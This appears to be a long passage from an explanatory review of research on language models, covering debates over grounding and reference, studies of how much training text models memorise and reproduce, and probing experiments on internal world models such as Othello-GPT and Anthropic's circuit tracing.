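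Very little extra information may be enough, though. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes that computers use for them. GPT-3 could then produce codes for names that weren't among the examples. But the codes are strings of digits, so Bender could say that GPT-3 had only matched forms with other forms.

### Can words refer without the speaker's help?

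Another reply accepts that meaning involves reference but denies that speakers need to know much to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks aren't about anybody. In their next example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. He read it in a short, mistaken article and knows nothing else about Peano.

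Luke's sentence is false because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved the theorem. But it is false about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. Nothing in Luke's head could make it refer to him, since Luke's one real belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. The word refers to Peano because of its history. People used the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached Luke.

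The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view of reference famous in the 1970s. In one of Putnam's examples, a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and calls it a beech. The speaker is wrong about the tree, so their word "beech" already refers to beeches. It does so partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees. In another example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The planet's inhabitants connect "water" with the same ideas that people on Earth do, yet their word refers to a different substance. This counts against Piantadosi and Hill if they want conceptual roles to settle what words refer to.

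A language model trained on Luke's article would have got the word "Peano" the same way he did. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the training data consists of forms with a history, not bare forms, and that this history can determine what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to it.

This claim and Bender and Koller's could both be true. Bender and Koller claim that a model can't learn the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen claim that a model's words can have that relation even if the model hasn't learned it. For example, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts although the octopus has no idea what a coconut is.

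Critics also doubt that a model belongs to the community whose history determines what words refer to. Gary Ostertag denies that models intend to use words as that community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children hardly have such explicit intentions either, and they leave open whether a model could have implicit ones. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald agree with the critics that models are outside the community, but argue that the models' words refer anyway.

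The hospital word-pair table raises a further difficulty. Its word "nurse" has the same long history as anyone else's. If that history is enough for reference, the table refers to nurses, and even a pure parrot can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen could exclude the table because it doesn't take part in conversation in anything like the normal way, which is their main reason for including ChatGPT. But then their argument depends heavily on the ability to converse, which the octopus also had, at least until it was asked for help with the bear.

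They finish with Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with a screen of text as the only contact with the world. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy is talking about the real world. If they are right, isolation from everything but text doesn't rule out reference. The example is a less useful guide to language models, because Izzy has a human brain and clearly wants something.

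### Can training connect a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière look at a system's internal states rather than its words. On their account, an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions: it carries information about that thing, and a selection process has kept the state because it carries that information. Biologists explain organs in a similar way. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but pumping is their function because it is why hearts have persisted. Having a function also makes error possible. If a state's function is to track edges in a scene, it is wrong when it responds and there is no edge.

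Language models easily meet the information condition, though their information is secondhand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it. A model also gets its information from what people have said, but it differs greatly from a person in getting all of it that way.

Selection is harder to establish, because the goal of pretraining is to predict tokens, which looks purely linguistic. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on preference training. If judges reward accurate answers, training strengthens the internal states that lead to them, and accuracy depends on how the world is. They also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by storing the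 descriptions. Their best example is a small network that was trained on the moves of a board game and has internal states that track the board.

The argument from preference training depends on what the judges reward. In the comparison about ketchup and smoothies, they chose a false answer. Where judges are consistently wrong, training selects for states that track their opinions instead of the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can allow for this, since they apply the argument only where accuracy was among the criteria, and a state can have the function of tracking something without doing it well. But the connection to the world will then be good for some subjects and bad for others.

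Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but thinks they haven't solved the problem. Others reject the whole approach. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper, objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a model differs from an industrial controller, which people also tune until it guides a machine successfully.

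Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly accept that a system can have states that represent the world without understanding anything or having a mind. Objections about understanding therefore don't refute their conclusion, but they do show how modest it is.

Their account has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random numbers that by chance exactly match those in a fully trained chatbot. The random network has no history of selection, so its states represent nothing, at least until somebody trains it a little. Yet the two would give identical answers to every question, so no test of what a model can do could detect meaning in this sense.

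### What changes with images, tools and feedback?

Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that a system might learn meaning from data that pairs text with something else, to the extent that the data shows what speakers intend. Many current systems therefore fall outside the argument as stated, though it is unclear how far.

Code is the clearest case, because reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests provides information about what the code does, which Bender and Koller excluded from their Java example. Someone who fully accepts their argument can still say that a model trained this way learns what Java means. Most other subjects have no test this exact, and preference training uses human opinions instead. Those opinions carry some information about meaning, because the judges read and understood the answers, but the model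 receives only a ranking or a score.

Images would help the octopus by letting it find the coconut, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images ground anything by themselves. Linking the word "dog" to a pattern of pixels links one representation to another, without explaining what connects the pixels to dogs. For the same reason, they don't think attaching a chatbot to a separately built robot gives the chatbot new powers of reference. In their view, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, which depends on whether training favoured certain states because they helped the system get things right.

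Some newer robots do meet that description. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from combinations of images, language and records of movement. Training favours internal states that help such a model choose actions that work.

Tools are harder to classify. An agent can search the web, run a program, read the error message and try again. Everything that comes back to it is text, so on a strict view it is still only exchanging forms. But the text now depends on what the agent just did, so a false assumption about a file or a program tends to produce an error. The octopus couldn't try out a catapult and see whether the coconut flew. However, unless developers later train the model on the results, the feedback leaves its parameters unchanged and matters only for the current task. It is also unclear whether the meaning would belong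 to the model or to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière raise but don't answer.

### What are linguists disagreeing about?

The recent dispute among linguists is as much about grammar as about meaning. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted for publication along with replies from other researchers. They argue that language models learn a lot about the structure of language and are useful evidence about how people might learn it, but don't make linguistic theory unnecessary.

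One of those replies, *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025), goes further. The psychologist Gary Lupyan is answering critics such as Elliot Murphy and colleagues, who argued that ChatGPT lacks basic principles of linguistic structure, partly because it couldn't draw the correct tree diagram of a sentence. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either but speaks perfectly well. He thinks a system should be judged by whether it can use language.

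Lupyan also calls the parrot label "an insult to people's intelligence", since it implies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users can't tell competent language from repetition. This is a weak argument. The number of users is good evidence that the text is useful, but it doesn't refute Bender's claim that people read meaning into fluent text whether or not any meaning is behind it.

In an informal experiment by Lupyan, people and GPT-5 tried to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers rated the two sets about equally meaningless. Lupyan also found that base models could write something implausible, like a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write real nonsense. A little further training gave them the ability, although the training examples included no judgments about grammar. To write grammatical nonsense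 on purpose, a system has to distinguish being grammatical from making sense. Bender could answer that sensible sentences also have a statistical pattern, so a system could avoid that pattern without knowing what any of the words mean.

In *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Łukasz Borchmann argues for dropping the demand for grounding altogether. Borchmann follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. If language is text, then a model of text is a model of language. The proper test is then whether the model has mastered the relations within the text, just as people rely on a calculator without first asking whether it understands what "1+2" means.

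But Mańczak also held that although most words can be defined using other words, a few have to be taken as self-evident. This is close to Harnad's point about the dictionary, and Borchmann doesn't explain where a language model would get the meanings of those few. The calculator is also a poor example, since most people would agree that it doesn't understand arithmetic.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

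In a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The split may not reflect different predictions. *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that much of the dispute comes from treating "understanding" as one thing. Text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing how language is structured, but not if it means being able to act in the world. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus fails to understand "by definition" once understanding requires access to intentions.

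The answer for a model trained only on text changes with the definition:

| What "meaning" or "understanding" requires | Is text enough? | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering what a speaker intends (Bender and Koller) | Not if form reveals nothing about intentions | A fact: how much text does reveal |
| Knowing which expressions have the same value (Merrill and colleagues) | In some formal languages, provably; in others, provably not | A fact: which kind natural languages resemble, if mistakes are allowed |
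| Concepts that relate to each other in the right way (Piantadosi and Hill) | In principle, yes | A fact: what relations a given model has learned |
| Words that refer to things (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Possibly | Mostly a definition: what it takes to belong to a community of speakers |
| Internal states selected for tracking the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | In limited areas, perhaps | Both: what training selects for, and whether history matters |
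| Picking out a coconut | No, without some link between words and images or objects | Little: how many examples it takes to make the link |

Bender's position is hardest to refute where it depends on a definition. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, and having an intention requires a mind, then nothing a language model writes will show that it means anything. But the argument also needs the factual premise that form alone reveals nothing useful about meaning, and that premise is false. People write about the world they live in and mostly write what they believe, so their text contains information about the world and their beliefs. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick concludes that researchers have to examine a model's internal representations to find out how much of that information it has picked up, and that thought experiments can't substitute for this work.

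## How much of what models write is copied from their training data?

Authors suing AI companies say language models are giant copying machines that store and recombine their books, while the companies say models contain only "statistical correlations". In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) argue that both sides oversimplify.

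"Copying" can mean either how much of its training text a model can reproduce or how much of what it ordinarily writes comes from that text. A model could store a whole novel and almost never quote it. The parrot paper's claim that models recombine text they have seen is about what they ordinarily write, but much of the research measures what they can reproduce.

### Measuring copying and novelty

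*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely used test for word-for-word memorisation. Researchers give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and always choose the most likely next token. If the model continues with exactly the words that came next in the training data, the passage is "extractable". For example, a passage containing a phone number is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with the number from the training text. Carlini and colleagues required an exact match of 50 tokens, about 25 words in their data.

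A test for exact copying misses a passage that differs from the original by a single comma. Measures of near-copying therefore allow a few differences, usually by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other. In an example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model has a 14% chance of producing the exact passage, but at least a 36% chance of producing either that passage or a near-copy.

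Novelty measures start instead with the text that the model writes. McCoy and colleagues took this approach with a set of tests called RAVEN. William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar used "n-gram novelty". *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) defines this as the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that occur nowhere in the training data.

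The result depends heavily on $n$. The hospital word-pair table produced "The nurse said he was busy" from a training text of four sentences. The novelty of that sentence is:

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the sentence | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 5 | 0 (0%) |
| 3 words | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| 4 words | 3 | 3 (100%) |

A high score at longer lengths rules out playback of whole passages, but a system can earn one just by joining pairs of words.

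### What do models memorise?

Carlini and colleagues tested models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of text. They found that memorisation rises with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and prompt length. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

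Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. These percentages are high because of how the researchers chose the sample. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training data as a whole.

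Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. In books published after the Llama 3.1 models finished training, the only passages that met the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations.

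Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages across Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole book. No model in the study had memorised even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

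Famous books appear in many places online, at least in part, so repetition probably explains some of the difference. It can't be the only reason, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. How a developer prepares the data and trains the model also seems to matter a great deal. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting some commercial chatbots to reproduce text from books too, though not every attempt succeeded.

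### Why can't a model store all of its training text?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold by training small ones on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no grammar or facts, so the only way to predict them better than chance is to store them. The amount stored is

$$\text{mem} = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta)$$

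where $H(x)$ is the number of bits needed to write out the data $x$, and $H(x \mid \theta)$ is the number still needed by someone who can use the model $\theta$ to predict it. Each token in the experiment was one of 2,048 possibilities, which takes 11 bits to specify, so a string of 64 tokens took 704 bits. If the model's predictions cut that to 200 bits, it would have stored the other 504.

As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, like one that Meta released in 2024. Its capacity for each token of training text would be

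$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits per token}$$

Storing the text would take far more than that. Even if a general knowledge of English narrowed every next token down to two equally likely options, recording which one came next would take one bit, and the model could store only about one token in 520. Real text is less predictable than this on average, so the fraction would be smaller still.

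The 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and it depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up. The conclusion holds for any of these figures. Developers often use 16 bits for each parameter. Even if all 16 stored only text, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold less than 1% of its training data, assuming each token takes one bit to store.

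Larger models can store a larger share of their training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would have about a tenth of a bit for each training token, enough to store perhaps a tenth of the text at one bit per token. At that rate, a book of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 bits, so even the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 288,000 such books if it stored nothing else. A model can therefore have memorised *Harry Potter* and still be unable to store most of its training text.

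Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. When there was more text than a model could store, it retained less about each passage and got better at predicting passages it hadn't seen. One explanation they offer is that a full model has to save space by using the same information for many texts. These results are good evidence that language models don't just store snippets of text, but they don't show how sophisticated the shared information is, since a table of word pairs also summarises many texts at once.

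### How much of a model's ordinary output is copied?

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave ordinary writing tasks to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for word-for-word matches of at least 50 characters. These matches made up 7% to 15% of the output on average, depending on the model. Almost all answers contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% one of 1,000. The web text was a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data, so the real figures are probably higher.

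Models' explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as their creative writing did, and the encyclopaedia articles they wrote had an average overlap of more than 27%. The longest matches were mostly code, although one model reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

People copied less than the models did. Aerni and colleagues collected short stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended. In each group, the median text had no 50-character matches, whereas for some models such matches made up as much as 7.5% of the median text. However, the film reviews had an average overlap of over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that were at least 80% copied, 101 took text from older reviews on the same site.

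Some of the gap between models and people comes from clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a model could write without copying any particular source. But when the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before their training ended as for later ones, which clichés can't easily explain.

Barmina and colleagues could search the actual training data, because they used three models whose developers had published it. The largest was OLMo 3 32B, which has about 6 trillion tokens of training text. They looked for outputs containing at least 50 tokens in a row from that text:

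| What the model received | Outputs with a 50-token match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% is for OLMo 3 with no prompt. Most of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected in this setting were coding exercises and other code, and the other models often produced software licences or standard notices. People nearly always give a chatbot a prompt, so the first two rows are closer to ordinary use. But they don't measure it directly, because all three models were base models, and later training could change how often a model copies.

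Another test found little copying even when the prompt came from the training data. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gave models the first half of documents from its large collection of Portuguese text. More than 99% of the continuations shared no run of more than six words with the original.

### When is a match not a copy?

A model can also reproduce a passage it hasn't memorised, by predicting it well. To separate prediction from memorisation, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it couldn't have memorised. Predictability therefore explains about a quarter of the apparent copying at this length. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match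 is much better evidence of memorisation.

Longer matches are not always copied from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models could complete even after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. In one, the prompt lists some dates in December and the model continues with the right days of the week, which it could do by counting.

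Cooper and colleagues object that such studies overlook near-copies left in the data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) supports their objection. In its experiment, ten copies of a passage with four tokens changed in each left almost as strong a trace in the model as ten exact copies. Deleting only the exact copies therefore isn't enough to show that a model never learned a passage. Both explanations are probably right, for different passages. A model can produce the calendar without a near-copy in its training data, but it almost certainly needs one to reproduce a distinctive paragraph from a novel.

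A model can also memorise text that it will in practice never produce. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a newer book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything comparable in the newer book. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Producing a passage that only just met the standard would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

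### Does new wording mean new ideas?

Searching for exact matches misses paraphrases. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, searched for both. They compared novels, poems and speeches by people, mostly professional writers, with text from models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. For each word, they checked whether it was part of a longer sequence that also appeared in 900 million web documents. If it wasn't, they counted its context as new.

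When only sequences of 11 words or more were counted, the share of words in new contexts was 3.7 percentage points higher for human novelists than for an OLMo model. Counting close paraphrases as well widened the gap to 16.3 points, so many of the model's long sequences were new only in their wording. The models' text also had more in common with a small number of sources than human novels did. With sequences of at least five words, and only the 50 best-matching documents for each text, 57% of the words in human novels were in new contexts, compared with 33% for the models.

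Preference training seems to make the wording more conventional. Lu and colleagues add up the shares for different lengths to get a "creativity index". After RLHF, the index fell by 30% when they counted only exact matches, but by 9% when they also counted paraphrases. They suggest the models had learned a style that the judges liked.

These comparisons put the models at a disadvantage, because professional novelists are more original than most people who write and the models are now old. The index also measures unusual phrasing better than it measures creativity. An argument or story may be new even if it contains an 11-word sequence that resembles one on the web.

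Language models copy some of what they write, particularly code, standard notices and parts of famous books, and they copy more than people do. But the parrot paper's claim that they recombine text they have seen is false if it means that they mostly reproduce stored passages. They don't have room to store most of their training text, and their responses to ordinary prompts rarely contain long matches with it.

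Bender means a looser kind of repetition, because she takes "stochastic" to imply that it isn't verbatim. Counting how many of a model's word sequences are new therefore can't confirm or refute her claim. A proof of a new theorem may consist largely of stock phrases such as "it follows that", and a sentence that nobody has written before may only repeat an old idea.

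## Do models represent the situations that text describes?

The parrot paper also claims that language models have no model of the world, meaning an internal representation of the situation a text describes, which the system uses to produce its output. The hospital word-pair table doesn't have one, because when it reaches "said" it has no record of who is speaking. A neural network might have one, and the best way to find out is to examine the numbers inside it.

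### Reading a network and editing it

A neural network processes text in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers for a token into a new list, and the last list gives the scores for the next token. Anyone who has the model can record these lists, which make up the network's internal activity. But the numbers have no labels, because training sets the parameters without anyone deciding what each number should stand for.

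A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one property from this activity. Suppose the text is a record of a board game. The researchers run the network on many games, record its activity after each move, and note what was on a given square at the time. They train the probe to predict the square's contents from the activity, then test it on other games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, just multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results:

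$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $x$ is the network's activity, $W$ is the table of weights, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities, for example that the square is black, white or empty.

A successful probe proves little by itself. The moves of a game determine the board position, so even a network that stored only the list of moves would contain all the information about the position, and a powerful enough probe could work out the position itself. The network might also contain a representation that has no effect on its output. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, make this point by calling probing "correlational, not causal".

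An intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe detected. Researchers change the network's internal activity to represent a different situation, then check whether its output fits that situation. For example, if they change a white disc to black in that activity, the network should start predicting moves that are legal only with a black disc there.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

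The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change the colour of discs several squares away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is where.

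Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and each of the 60 squares where a player can move had its own token. The network received no rules, no picture of a board and no information about which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

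Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to read the board. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than they did on a network with random parameters. A slightly more complex probe got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the random network.

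Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the edit cut that to 0.12. It worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned which moves to predict in those positions by memorizing similar games.

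The more complex probe might still have been working out part of the board position itself. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. Li's group had looked for black and white discs, but the network represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which makes sense because the same rule then works for both players. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, which is too simple a calculation to work out an Othello position from a list of moves, so the network must have done that.

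The discovery also made editing much easier. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed list of numbers $v$, standing for "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the activity at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on its internal representation of the board, though. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. By then most squares are filled and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board representation still changes the network's late moves, which suggests that it uses both the representation and a simpler rule.

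The result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard did a similar experiment with Karel, a simple programming language for steering a robot around a grid. They trained a network on Karel programs, each preceded by a few examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The grids in between never appeared in the data, but a probe could read them from the network's activity, and the probe became more accurate as training went on.

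To check whether the probe was computing the grids itself, Jin and Rinard gave the robot's commands different meanings and trained new probes to read the grids that would result. If the network had stored only the commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the original. They did worse, so the network's activity reflected what the commands really do. The result shows that a few examples of what programs do can be enough for a network to represent the intermediate steps. It isn't quite a counterexample to Bender and Koller's argument about Java, because they exclude sample inputs and outputs from the training data.

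Othello and Karel are small worlds with fixed rules, and the text used in these experiments fully determines what happens in them. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes and is sometimes false. The experiments therefore show that next-token training can produce a world model, but not that it has done so in any particular chatbot.

### Intermediate steps in a commercial model

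In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for such representations in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They approximated it with a "replacement model" that uses 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. They traced how these features affect each other on a given prompt, then tested the resulting explanations by editing the original model.

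In one case, the researchers gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Although a model could get this right from a similar memorised sentence, here the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it produced "Sacramento".

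This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt never mentions it. A memorised sentence about Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the right answer for California. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a shortcut with the two-step calculation. This is less like a map than the Othello board is, because it covers only a few facts about places. It could be a chain of associations, but one that links places and their capitals instead of neighbouring words in a sentence.

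In another case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but the same edit elsewhere in the line had no effect.

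The poem shows that a model can produce one token at a time and still choose a later word in advance. This is evidence against the idea that a model only ever looks for the next plausible piece. It is much weaker evidence of a world model, because the model represented a word it was going to write, not a rabbit or a carrot. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans.

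Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and it doesn't explain why the original model uses some earlier tokens and not others. The edits to the original model make the explanations for these cases credible, but the cases don't show how often the model works this way.

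### Can a network give good directions without a good map?

A system might perform well on ordinary tasks while representing the world badly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this by training networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and some from routes that wandered randomly.

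The networks scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that weren't in its training data. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from that network's activity in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, a network with a good map would allow exactly the same directions from there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

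They also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. The maps had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because a map drawn from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

The researchers tested the networks on detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

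However, a network whose directions produce a bad map may still contain a good one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity of the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate map, in which they could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the taxi's position and checked whether the network's next move was right for the new location. It was right in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection and none when they made no edit.

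Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to errors in how the network represents its current position, which it has to distinguish from more than 4,000 intersections using overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long trip and still far from the destination, a situation that is rare in the training data, the pattern for the current intersection gets weaker and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of trips with detours that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%, so position errors explain some of the trouble with detours but probably not all of it.

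This corrects the 2024 conclusion for one of the networks but confirms it for the others. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on nearly shortest routes. Both networks find routes well but represent streets poorly. The earlier probe's 91% made the network trained on shortest routes look much better because it counted moments during rides, whereas the newer measure counts intersections the network represents reliably.

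The difference between the networks probably comes from their training data. Shortest routes reuse the same streets and never show what happens after a wrong turn. Random routes cover far more of the city, and predicting which turns are possible on them requires knowing where the taxi is.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The same question arises in physics, where good predictions came before good explanations. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

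$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force depends on the two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and on the distance $r$ between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. If the network already represented masses and distances, it should have needed only a little further training to learn Newton's law.

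Vafa and colleagues studied a network that could predict orbits but did not recover Newton's law of gravity. It gave a different, senseless formula for the force in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions did recover Newton's law, so the task was possible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules that worked for predicting orbits but not for other tasks.

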